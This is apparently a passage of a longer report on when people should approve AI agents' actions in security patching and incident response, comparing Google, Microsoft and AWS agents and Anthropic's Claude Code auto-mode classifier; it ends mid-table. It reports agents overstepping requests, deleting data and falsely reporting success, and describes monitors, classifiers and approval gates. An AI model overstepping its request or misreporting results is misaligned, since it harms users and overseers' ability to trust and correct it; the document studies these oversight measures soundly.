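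With most of these tools, a person approves the fix before it is merged into the shared code. If a company deploys every merge automatically, whoever approves the merge also approves the deployment. The customer must set permissions that enforce this approval. Atlassian's agent, for example, can write to the repository, so the main branch's protection rules must prevent it from merging its own work.

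Atlassian says one of its teams resolved more than 120 vulnerabilities in three months and merged more than 55 of the agent's pull requests, 95 percent of them without rework or failed tests. This suggests the pipeline handles routine updates well, but the tests and reviews behind the 95 percent figure could have missed faults.

### What waiting costs

Attackers can keep using a flaw while its fix is in review. According to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*, Clemens Viernickel, a product director at Google Cloud, said that finding a vulnerability now takes minutes to days, while developing, testing and approving a patch takes 20 to 70 days. Google sells a tool for closing that gap, and the estimate doesn't separate approval time from development and testing. But if approval takes even a few days, a company might reasonably ask whether the review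 does more harm than good.

The approval rule gives a way to check. Suppose the flaw in the shop's search page costs an average of $10,000 for each day it stays open, counting both the chance of an attack and the likely damage. Of the fixes that reach a reviewer, 10 percent are faulty, and each faulty one would cost $400,000. The reviewer catches 60 percent of them. The expected benefit of review is

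0.10 × 0.60 × $400,000 = **$24,000**

Leaving the flaw open during a two-day review costs $20,000. That is $4,000 less than the review is worth, before counting the reviewer's time. A 2.4-day delay would cancel the benefit and a 20-day wait would cost $200,000, so the objection is right about slow reviews.

If the review takes four hours instead, the delay costs about $1,700 and the shop comes out more than $22,000 ahead. The reviewer may not have to read faster, since a fix that takes two days to approve may spend most of that time in a queue. The shop can put security fixes in a separate queue with a named reviewer on duty, and have the agent prepare the attack, the variations and the list of similar queries beforehand. Even if the quicker review caught only 10 percent of faulty fixes, its $4,000 benefit would be more than twice the cost of the delay.

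Reviewers also send back some good fixes. If they sent back 5 percent of good fixes, delaying each by a day, the average cost of a review would rise by $450. This is small next to $24,000, but it would grow quickly if each rejected fix went to the back of a long queue.

If someone publishes a working attack, the daily cost of exposure could suddenly rise, say to $100,000. The four-hour review would then cost about $16,700 and the two-day review $200,000. The shop could switch off order search during the review. If the inconvenience to customers costs $1,000 a day, a two-day review would cost $2,000, provided no other page has the same flaw.

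A partial fix can also give the team time in an emergency, when most attackers may be copying the published exploit. Le and colleagues argue that a fix that stops the known exploit but breaks part of a feature is strictly worse than no fix, because it gives false assurance. That claim is too strong for emergencies. The false assurance comes from treating the work as finished, so the team should label the fix as temporary and keep the ticket open.

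### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Urgent security work can cause harm through a minor supporting change, as it did in an outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. According to its postmortem (Cloudflare, 2025), the company was protecting customers against CVE-2025-55182, a critical flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use. The postmortem does not mention an AI agent.

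Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each incoming request in memory to check it for attacks. To catch attacks on the React flaw, the company began raising the maximum size of that part from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, releasing the change in stages. Engineers then noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the larger size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers decided to switch it off.

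They made this second change through a configuration system that has no staged rollout and reaches every server within seconds. To switch the tool off, they skipped a type of rule that nobody had skipped this way before. This triggered a fault that had been in the code on Cloudflare's older servers for years. The program looked for the results of the skipped rule, found none and failed.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached Cloudflare's whole network within about a minute. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50, and engineers had reversed the change everywhere by 09:12. For those 25 minutes, affected customers' websites returned errors. These customers account for about 28 percent of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles.

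A human reviewer might well have approved the second change, because it switched off an internal tool that nobody needed at the time and the engineers followed a standard procedure. A staged rollout would have been more likely to catch the fault. If Cloudflare had sent the change to 1 percent of its servers for five minutes, and the affected customers' traffic was evenly spread, the fault would have hit about 0.3 percent of traffic, probably for long enough to trigger an alert. At the shop's invented exposure cost of $10,000 a day, a five-minute pause costs about $35.

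Cloudflare already knew about this weakness. On 18 November, another security-related change had spread across its whole network and caused a longer outage. The company was still building staged rollouts for configuration data when the December outage happened. It then suspended all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them.

### An emergency path

A company needs a faster review process for fixes to flaws that attackers are already using, or can easily use because someone has published a working attack. Without one, engineers will improvise under pressure. Containing an active intrusion is a separate task from fixing the flaw, but the two often happen together.

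A named person on duty should decide when to use the emergency path. The agent can recommend it but shouldn't be able to start it, because an attacker could plant a false claim of urgency in a vulnerability report. At the shop, the path could work like this:

1. The engineer on duty switches off order search if the business can manage without it.
2. The agent prepares the smallest patch that stops the attack, without any tidying or unrelated improvements.
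3. An owner of the code, or a deputy chosen in advance, has 30 minutes to review it. They see the attack succeed on the old version and fail on the new one, read every changed line and confirm that a rollback works.
4. The patch goes to 1 percent of visitors for five minutes, 10 percent for ten minutes, and then everyone.
5. By the end of the next working day, a second reviewer completes the full procedure, including the variations and the search for sibling flaws.

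If the search page has 10,000 visitors an hour, about eight people would use the new version in the first five minutes. That is enough to notice if every search fails, but not if only Taylor's does. Short stages get the fix out faster but can miss failures like Taylor's, so the full review still has to happen afterwards.

Every other change made during the emergency, including changes to configuration and testing tools, should go through the same stages. Any special permissions should expire when the emergency ends. The team should count how often it uses this path. If most security fixes go through it, the ordinary review is probably too slow.

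### Dependency updates that can skip review

Most programs use outside libraries, called dependencies, and many security fixes only replace a library with a newer version. The agent doesn't write the new code, so the main risks are that the new version behaves differently or that someone has tampered with it. Human review often adds little because few reviewers read the library's code.

An update can reasonably skip individual approval if it meets all of these conditions:

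- It replaces a library that the program already uses with a minor release from the same publisher.
- It changes only the version number and the file that records exact versions, and adds no new libraries or installation scripts.
- The library doesn't handle logins, payments, encryption or permissions.
- The program's tests use the features that depend on the library.
- The new version has been public for at least a week, with no reports of tampering.
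- The release goes out in stages and rolls back automatically if a measurement crosses its limit.

These updates are then pre-approved actions. Ordinary software should check the conditions, because a language model may apply them inconsistently. *Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks* describes an agent that was supposed to notify colleagues only about critical vulnerabilities. Despite repeated and emphatic instructions, it kept including less serious ones. Its developer solved the problem by moving the filtering into ordinary code, and left the agent to work out who should receive each alert.

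A clean record is useful evidence for exempting some updates from human review, but it takes a long time to build. Even if none of 55 merged updates caused harm, the true rate of harmful updates could plausibly be as high as 5 percent. Atlassian still has engineers approve every merge, and a company starting out should do the same until it has a longer record.

The one-week wait conflicts with the need to fix serious flaws quickly. OWASP recommends blocking packages below a minimum age because a malicious release may go unnoticed at first, but this would also block urgent security updates, which are always new. If attackers are already using the flaw, a person should check who published the new version and what it changes, and then decide whether to install it early.

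## Approving actions during a live incident

At the online shop, a four-hour review of a security fix costs about $1,700. A company loses that much in ten seconds of an outage that costs $10,000 a minute. Reviewers who approve actions during an incident therefore have much less time than other reviewers, and usually worse evidence.

Suppose a third of payments at a large retailer start failing at 3 a.m., and the alert doesn't show why. The cause could be the new code the company released at 1 a.m., the delays its card processor has reported, or an unusually busy data centre. The engineer on call needs ten minutes to wake up, log in and read the agent's proposal. Meanwhile, customers keep retrying their payments, which doubles the load, so a restart that was safe at 3 a.m. might now overload the remaining servers.

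The damage grows while the engineer waits for better evidence. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) includes this problem in its model of how to respond to cyberattacks. The responder sees only logs and alerts, not the true state of the network. Every action also takes time, from a few seconds to isolate a machine to about half an hour to scan and reconfigure the affected systems.

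### Investigation, mitigation and permanent repair

An agent needs different permissions to find out what is wrong, to stop the harm and to remove the cause.

Investigation only requires reading, so an agent can begin without approval. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* says the company's operations agent starts investigating as soon as an alarm or ticket arrives, looks for the root cause and proposes a mitigation plan. Google's alert agents search monitoring data, logs and recent changes in parallel, then attach their findings to the alert. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say each finding links to its source, so an engineer can check it. However, a large search may slow a database that is already under heavy load, so an investigating agent needs limits on how much it can request.

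Mitigation changes production, so an agent should wait for approval unless people have approved the action in advance. Typical mitigations are restarting a server, rolling back a release, switching off a feature or sending traffic elsewhere. Many work without a full diagnosis. If one data centre is failing, moving customers to another helps whether the cause is a broken network switch or a bad configuration file.

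A permanent repair can usually wait until the service is healthy and then go through the ordinary review for a deployment or security fix. AWS describes a pipeline in which DevOps Agent passes its findings to the coding agent Kiro, which edits the code and opens a pull request. A person's approval then triggers the deployment, and AWS presents this as the only human step. That is reasonable if the reviewer has time to read the change. If the service is still down, the reviewer is under the same pressure as the on-call engineer and has to judge code that has never run in production, so it is safer to mitigate the incident first.

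### Google's levels of autonomy

Google defines five levels of autonomy by who does each part of the response.

| Level | Monitors | Investigates | Approves | Carries out the action | Directs a response with several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
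| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Google's table labels the approval column "Mitigate", but the accompanying text shows that it refers to approval. L2 and L3 agents do the same investigation and carry out the same action, but an L3 agent can act without a person accepting its plan, though only in specific, well-defined scenarios. An L4 agent could manage a whole incident, including one that no written procedure covers. It would try another mitigation if the first failed and reverse any that made things worse.

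AI Operator, Google's agent for handling production alerts, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. It shows its reasoning step by step on a screen where the on-call engineer can comment or redirect it. If it can't find the cause, or the incident is outside its limits, it hands the incident to a person with everything it has found. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain how Google separates critical operations from minor incidents, which is probably what another company would most need to know.

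AI Operator makes a new plan whenever a mitigation fails to clear the alert, which is close to the repeated attempts that define L4. A company that copies this design should limit the number of attempts, because several actions that are each reasonable can together leave a system in a state that nobody understands.

AI Operator sends each request to a separate execution service, parts of which Google calls Actus. If the service finds an elevated risk, it downgrades an L3 request to L2 so that a person has to decide. The service also provides an emergency stop, the Red Button, which engineers can use to withdraw L3 permissions everywhere. This is useful in a large and confusing outage because agents can keep investigating and proposing actions while people make all the decisions.

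To move from L2 to L3, an agent must show a sustained and statistically significant success rate against Google's "Golden data", records of past incidents that human experts have verified. Much of this data is collected when an engineer declares an incident mitigated. Software suggests a precise description of what fixed the incident, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects it. Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents. To get credit for proposing a rollback, an agent has to name the exact program and version, as the verified record does.

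This test is demanding, although a tired engineer may accept a slightly wrong description just to close the incident. Google doesn't publish the success rate it requires. A company would need about 300 correct proposals in a row to be 95 percent confident that an agent is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Google may see that many similar incidents in a few months, but the online shop might not see them in ten years, so a small company has to rely more on choosing actions that are harmless when they are wrong.

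Google reports faster mitigation only from tools that assist engineers. One tool suggests a likely cause, and Google's A/B tests showed that it reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10 percent. Another builds a dashboard for each incident, and Google says it reduced mitigation time by roughly 44 percent for the incidents it supports. Google doesn't describe a controlled comparison for the 44 percent figure, and the supported incidents may be easier than others. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Google gives no error rate or time saving for it, so Google's figures don't show that removing human approval speeds up recovery.

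### One request to divert traffic

Suppose a service runs in five data centres, each able to handle 100,000 requests a second. One of them starts returning errors, and the agent proposes diverting its traffic to the other four. Google has described the checks such an action must pass, but not their exact order or limits, so the order and numbers here are illustrative.

1. The agent selects the traffic-diversion tool from a list that the execution service provides, and names the data centre.
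2. The service turns the request into an exact plan and does a dry run.
3. It confirms that the plan addresses an open incident and that nobody else is already changing the same system.
4. It checks that the other data centres have enough capacity, and that the company hasn't diverted too much traffic already.
5. It assesses the risk under current conditions, including the time of day.
6. It carries out the plan or asks a person to approve it, and afterwards checks whether the action succeeded.

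| | Quiet morning | Evening peak |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second at each data centre | 60,000 | 78,000 |
| Load on each of the other four after diversion | 75,000 | 97,500 |
| Spare capacity | 25% | 2.5% |
| Risk | Low | High |
| Result | The service diverts the traffic and notifies an engineer | The service asks an engineer for approval |

The command is the same in both cases, but it is riskier in the evening. In the morning, the worst likely result of an unnecessary diversion is slightly slower pages for some customers. In the evening, a small rise in traffic could overload the four healthy data centres. That could harm every customer, whereas leaving the traffic alone harms at most a fifth of them.

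Besides approving or rejecting the agent's proposal, the engineer can choose a different action. Diverting only half of the traffic would bring each of the other data centres to 87,750 requests a second, which leaves a reasonable margin. Adding capacity first might be better still if it takes only a minute or two. The agent should prepare these alternatives while it waits, because an engineer under pressure will probably choose from the options on the screen.

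If each data centre were handling 85,000 requests, diverting all traffic from one would leave each of the remaining four with 106,250, which is more than they can handle. The service should then refuse the diversion even if an engineer has approved it. Google takes this approach to capacity and applies the same check whether a person or an agent makes the request. Human approval is more useful for plans that pass the fixed checks but leave little room for error.

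This arrangement leaves people with the hardest decisions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also argue that trying to artificially preserve engineers' skill at manual intervention is counterproductive, and that engineers should design safety limits instead. But an engineer who hasn't diverted traffic by hand for two years may be poorly prepared to judge a risky diversion at peak load. Regular exercises would help, even if agents handle all the routine cases.

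### What ten minutes of waiting costs

The approval rule compares the harm that a review prevents with the cost of the review and the delay. Suppose an outage costs $10,000 a minute and an engineer needs ten minutes to respond. The agent's proposed mitigation is wrong 10 percent of the time, each error costs $600,000, and the engineer catches half of the errors. The expected benefit of review is

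0.10 × 0.50 × $600,000 = **$30,000**

and the cost of waiting is

10 × $10,000 = **$100,000**

So requiring approval loses $70,000 on average. It would be worthwhile only if the engineer could respond in less than three minutes.

Agents still shouldn't act freely in every incident, because some actions do far more damage than others when they are wrong. Suppose the company has 100 such outages. In 90 of them, the agent proposes a reversible mitigation, and an error costs $600,000 as before. In the other ten, it proposes something irreversible, such as switching permanently to a copy of the database that lacks the last hour of orders, and an error costs $10 million. Everything else stays the same.

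| Policy | Cost of waiting | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | $10.0 million | $7.7 million | $17.7 million |
| The agent acts freely | None | $15.4 million | $15.4 million |
| A person approves only irreversible actions | $1.0 million | $10.4 million | $11.4 million |

Requiring approval for every action is the most expensive policy here. Waiting for reviews of reversible actions costs the company $9 million, and those reviews save only $2.7 million. Reviews of irreversible actions cost $1 million and save $5 million. The best policy is to approve reversible mitigations in advance and require a review before each irreversible action.

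The case for acting early is stronger when software can quickly undo a failed mitigation. If it does so after five minutes, the error may cost $50,000 instead of $600,000. A review would then prevent only $2,500 of expected harm, which justifies 15 seconds of waiting.

Whether approval is worthwhile can also change during an incident. Once the engineer is at the keyboard and can answer within a minute, waiting costs $10,000, which is less than the original $30,000 benefit of approval. A company could let the agent use its pre-approved mitigations until someone joins, then require approval for any mitigation that software can't quickly reverse. The agent should wake the engineer when it starts work, not after its first attempt has failed.

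### Writing a pre-approved mitigation

A person still reviews a pre-approved mitigation, but does so on an ordinary working day. The review only helps if the approval is specific. "The agent may fix payment problems" leaves every difficult decision until the incident. At the shop, an entry for gift-card payments might look like this:

- The trigger is that more than 20 percent of gift-card payments have failed for three minutes, according to the monitoring system.
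- The action is to turn off the setting that allows gift-card payments, and nothing else.
- The agent may do this once per incident, and not while anyone is deploying a change to checkout.
- If other payments don't return to normal within five minutes, software restores the setting and calls the engineer on duty.
- The engineer gets a message as soon as the agent acts.
- Bob approved the entry, and it expires after 90 days or when someone changes the payment code.

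Ordinary software should check the trigger and the limits. Otherwise, an agent that misreads a log could wrongly conclude that the conditions hold. An attacker could also trigger the action by deliberately causing failures. Before approving an entry, Bob should therefore imagine the agent taking the action for no good reason during the busiest hour of the year. The shop can survive an hour without gift cards, but it shouldn't pre-approve switching off all payments.

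An entry this precise may not need an AI agent. In *Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations*, Malesevic and Heiser include among Google's design principles that AI doesn't need to replace automation that already works. A script can turn off gift cards when a number crosses a limit. An agent is more useful when the alert is ambiguous and someone has to decide which of 20 approved mitigations fits.

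Google's principles also require backup options and contingency plans in case the AI fails. These matter during an outage because the fault that caused it may also cut the agent off from its logs or from the company that runs its model. Engineers should be able to carry out every approved mitigation without the agent, and should practise doing so.

### How well agents diagnose and repair failures

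The outage calculation assumed that the agent's mitigation is wrong 10 percent of the time. If it were wrong more than a third of the time, even a ten-minute wait for approval would be worthwhile. Published tests suggest that agents misdiagnose difficult failures at least a third of the time.

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three business software systems and more than 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. The best entry on its own leaderboard, a January 2025 agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly identified the cause in 11.34 percent of cases. That result is now mostly outdated. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists 34.9 percent for the much newer Claude Opus 4.6, but no other model for comparison.

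Models have scored higher on a more recent test, *ITBench-AA* (2026), which the evaluation company Artificial Analysis developed with IBM. Its 59 tasks are based on failures in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. In each task, the model must search a saved snapshot of logs, alerts and measurements, then list the components that caused the failure. When the test launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47 percent, GPT-5.5 46 percent and Qwen3.7 Max 42 percent. Newer models may well do better.

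A model scores zero on an attempt if it misses any of the true causes. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are correct, so a model that names the one real cause and one component that wasn't at fault gets 50 percent. A score of 47 percent therefore doesn't mean that the model was right in 47 percent of cases, because it reflects both missed causes and wrongly named components. A wrongly named component matters if the agent is about to restart or disconnect it.

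Longer investigations didn't produce better answers. GPT-5.5 took 31 steps on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored only 30 percent. Artificial Analysis found that models that investigated too much tended to list symptoms as causes. An engineer shouldn't assume a conclusion is right because the investigation was long.

There is less evidence on repair. In the original *ITBench*, agents resolved only 11.4 percent of the site reliability scenarios. That figure is from 2025 and isn't directly comparable with the newer diagnosis scores, because both the models and the tasks have changed. IBM and UC Berkeley later classified agents' mistakes in 310 recorded attempts at ITBench incidents. One of their categories is incorrect verification, in which an agent reports a success that didn't happen. Confirmation that a mitigation has worked should therefore come from the monitoring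 system rather than the agent's report.

These scores don't directly measure how often a mitigation would be wrong. An agent can blame the wrong program and still stop the outage by moving traffic away from the data centre where that program runs, or identify the cause correctly and choose a harmful remedy. Results also vary between systems. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) examines OpenRCA and two similar benchmarks, which together cover 11 subsystems, and warns against choosing a method for any one subsystem based on the best combined score. A company should record the agent's proposals during its own incidents and count how many would have worked before letting the agent act alone.

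### What Microsoft's and Amazon's agents can do without approval

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has two main modes. In Review mode, it proposes a change, such as restarting an application, and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change immediately and reports what it did. Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, but new incident response plans default to Autonomous.

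Microsoft has gradually loosened this default. In July 2025, it told preview users that they had to approve any action the agent took on their behalf. In March 2026, response plans still defaulted to Review, and an overall setting capped the autonomy of every plan. By June, Microsoft had changed the default for response plans to Autonomous, and the overall setting applied only to plans without a mode of their own. A customer who set up the agent in spring and added a plan in summer could easily have got a different level of oversight without noticing, so it is worth checking the mode of each plan.

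Review mode applies only to changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent can still send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without approval. Customers can restrict these actions with separate rules for each tool. These rules are important if another agent reads the messages and can act on them.

Microsoft suggests watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks and then switching to Autonomous mode for any pattern the team always approves. That may be long enough for a daily restart in staging. But a particular kind of production failure might occur only twice in that time, and two approvals are very little evidence that the agent can handle it without review.

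AWS is more restrictive. DevOps Agent could investigate but not change anything until 25 August 2026, when AWS let it carry out some actions with approval. AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes how the agent pauses when it needs permission for such an action and continues once someone approves or rejects it.

In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested the feature on two deliberately broken networks. In one, the agent found a missing route and asked for approval, and Takayama pressed a button to restore the connection. In the other, the agent proposed restoring a deleted firewall rule, but AWS didn't support that action, so an engineer would have had to restore the rule by hand. A short list of permitted actions prevents many mistakes but can also stop an agent from applying a correct fix.

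AWS's standard permissions for what *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) calls "operator-approved mutations" allow almost everything except changes to identities and accounts. These permissions are an upper limit, and for each approved action AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation. The agent refuses some operations even if a person approves them, including deleting databases, servers or storage. AWS expects a person to perform these operations with their own credentials.

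| Agent | What it can do without approval | What waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Operator | Investigate, and mitigate minor incidents if the execution service finds no elevated risk | Critical operations and anything the service considers risky |
| Azure SRE Agent in Review mode | Investigate, send messages and query outside sources | Changes to Azure infrastructure |
| Azure SRE Agent in Autonomous mode | Everything its permissions and tool rules allow | Only what the customer's tool rules specify |
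| AWS DevOps Agent | Investigate and propose a plan | Every supported change |

When AWS made DevOps Agent generally available, InfoQ (2026) reported that many developers on Reddit were asking who would be accountable for its actions. The later approval requirement partly settles this, because a person now decides on each change. But even the safest restart must now wait for approval, so if a customer's engineer takes ten minutes to wake up, the restart is delayed by ten minutes. According to AWS's *Document history*, AWS expanded the agent's actions in outside services such as GitHub and PagerDuty in November 2026. An approver should check what else such an action will trigger, since merging code on GitHub may also deploy it.

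Google's arrangement comes closest to the cheapest policy in the outage calculation. Azure customers can come close to it by using Autonomous mode only for narrow plans with reversible actions. AWS customers can leave urgent, reversible mitigations to ordinary scripts and use the agent for the rest.

### Isolating a machine during an intrusion

When an intruder is inside a company's network, the quickest response is often to isolate the machine they are using by cutting its connections, so that they can't use it to reach other machines. But if that machine runs the payment system, isolating it also stops payments. An attacker who can't break into the payment system might try to make it look infected so that the defenders shut it down.

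Whether an agent should isolate a machine before anyone has confirmed an intrusion depends on what the machine does. If one alert in five is real and an intruder does $5,000 of damage a minute, isolating the machine prevents an average of $1,000 of damage a minute. For an employee's laptop, that is far more than the cost of the lost work, so the agent should isolate it at once. Isolating a payment server that earns $2,000 a minute would cost twice as much as it saves. The agent could instead block only the suspicious connection and ask a person whether to isolate the server.

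*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested whether agents could block an attack on their own. The test simulated a small company network and an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. One agent looked for machines that were receiving commands from the attacker, and another looked for stolen data leaving the network. Each could request only a network block, by submitting a report in a fixed format. Ordinary software rejected reports that were incomplete or requested anything else.

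The agents contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials. The block came 26 to 76 seconds after the agent received its first instructions, with one machine infected and no files stolen. In the other five trials, the attack ran to completion, infecting seven machines and stealing four files. In four of these, the agent didn't submit a valid report, and in the fifth its report didn't confirm an attack. The newest model in the experiment, GPT-5.2, succeeded in all six of its trials, while GPT-4o mini succeeded in two of six.

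Few on-call engineers could have responded in 76 seconds. The failures also show that rejecting a badly written request to block an intruder leaves the intruder free to continue, whereas rejecting a badly written deployment request leaves production as it was. The software should therefore alert a person immediately when it rejects a request to block an intruder.

One trial shows why a narrow block is better than a broad one. The company's monitoring data and the attacker's commands were passing through the same outside address on different ports (numbered channels for network traffic). The agent blocked only the attacker's port. Blocking the whole address would have cut off the monitoring during the attack.

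Barbieri and colleagues didn't test how often the agents would block something innocent, because every trial included a real attack. They also used the same attack scenario each time. They acknowledge that a block can disrupt shared services, software updates or monitoring, and that their system has no time-limited blocks or extra review for shared machines. The experiment shows that an agent can quickly block a known kind of attack, but a company would need to run it on weeks of ordinary traffic before letting it isolate anything important.

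Following Microsoft's advice to use Review mode for security alerts would prevent an agent from wrongly shutting down the payment server, but it would also give a real intruder more time while the agent waits for an engineer to respond. A better rule is to let the agent temporarily block single connections and isolate ordinary laptops without asking, but require approval before it isolates any machine that many people depend on. The temporary blocks should expire after perhaps 30 minutes unless a person renews them.

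Later steps in the response call for more caution. Gao and colleagues divide recovery into containing the attack, assessing its extent, preserving evidence, removing the intruder, strengthening the system and restoring service. They trained a fairly small language model to plan these steps. On recorded incidents, its plans led to recovery up to 23 percent faster than plans from leading general-purpose models, but nobody carried out the plans on a live network. Their measure of success counts only the minutes until recovery, so it doesn't penalize a plan for sales lost by shutting down the payment server.

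In one example, ransomware has infected a server. The plan is to disconnect it, look for other infected machines, make a complete copy of its disk as evidence, and then wipe it. Reconnecting a server takes seconds, but nobody can recover evidence from a wiped disk without a copy. If the business can manage without the server for a while, the agent can disconnect it and copy the disk straight away, then wait for a person's approval to wipe it.

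## Whether human reviewers catch dangerous actions

Human approval prevents harm only if the reviewer notices that something is wrong. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, people stopped fewer than one in seven harmful actions. Most of the worked examples so far assumed that reviewers stop about half.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. Users had normally approved or refused commands one at a time. In auto mode, a language-model classifier decides instead, by judging whether each command is dangerous.

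Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 testers to do coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The classifier judged the same commands.

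The testers refused 143 commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6 percent. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier would have stopped alone, but 76 points more than a person would have.

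The testers did especially badly on the commands that the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, but they refused only 6, presumably because some commands were hard for both to recognise. Under the approval rule, reviewing the invented $500,000 deployment pays for itself if the reviewer stops 4 percent of harmful changes. These testers would meet that threshold on their own, but not as an addition to the classifier.

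The testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17 percent of those that appeared early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If hasty testers got through more requests before seeing it, that would explain part of the decline.

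### How far the result applies

The testers weren't working on their own systems, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. An engineer whose own database is at risk may well check more carefully. The experiment also covered only single commands that interrupted other work. At the online shop, Bob reviews a deployment request as a separate task, with evidence in front of him, so the experiment doesn't measure how often he would catch a fault.

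Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was defending a product change and its agents are more useful when people interrupt them less. Its post doesn't list the dangerous commands, describe the testers' experience, or report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. A classifier could score 100 percent by blocking everything, but overblocking probably doesn't explain this classifier's score, because it blocked very few harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier tests.

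People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaching actions.

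Two differences probably account for much of the gap. Yan's requests described each action in plain language, which a shell command doesn't do. Reviewers should also have refused more than a third of the actions in Yan's study, whereas Anthropic's testers might see dozens of harmless commands before the dangerous one. Production reviewers are closer to the testers' position, since most deployments are harmless. Even in Yan's easier setting, 12 of 34 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

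### Approval fatigue in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent if one request in 1,000 were dangerous.

Users respond differently to an agent's plans for whole tasks than to its commands, and reject 39 percent of the plans. They seem to think harder about plans. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that users spot more dangers in plans.

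The evidence that people tire of the requests is clearer, because many switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. About 62 percent of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31 reports, some of which were among those 80, the request showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

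Many developers say they don't read agents' permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 percent said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. More than three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so they may review requests less carefully than they reported.

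Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approve at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

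Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Companies can't count on a training course about agent risks to fix approval fatigue.

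Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Agents took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at the level of deleting production data, in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. The result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because a language model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so those who approve by hand may do riskier work.

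### How the classifier decides and what it misses

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit its project's files without a check. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services. Its default rules cover more than twenty kinds of dangerous action, such as production deployments, bulk deletion of cloud storage and switching off logs.

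The classifier works in two stages. The first gives only a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and instructions that an attacker hid in a file don't reach the classifier directly. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier was worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's request.

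In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of agents overstepping, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
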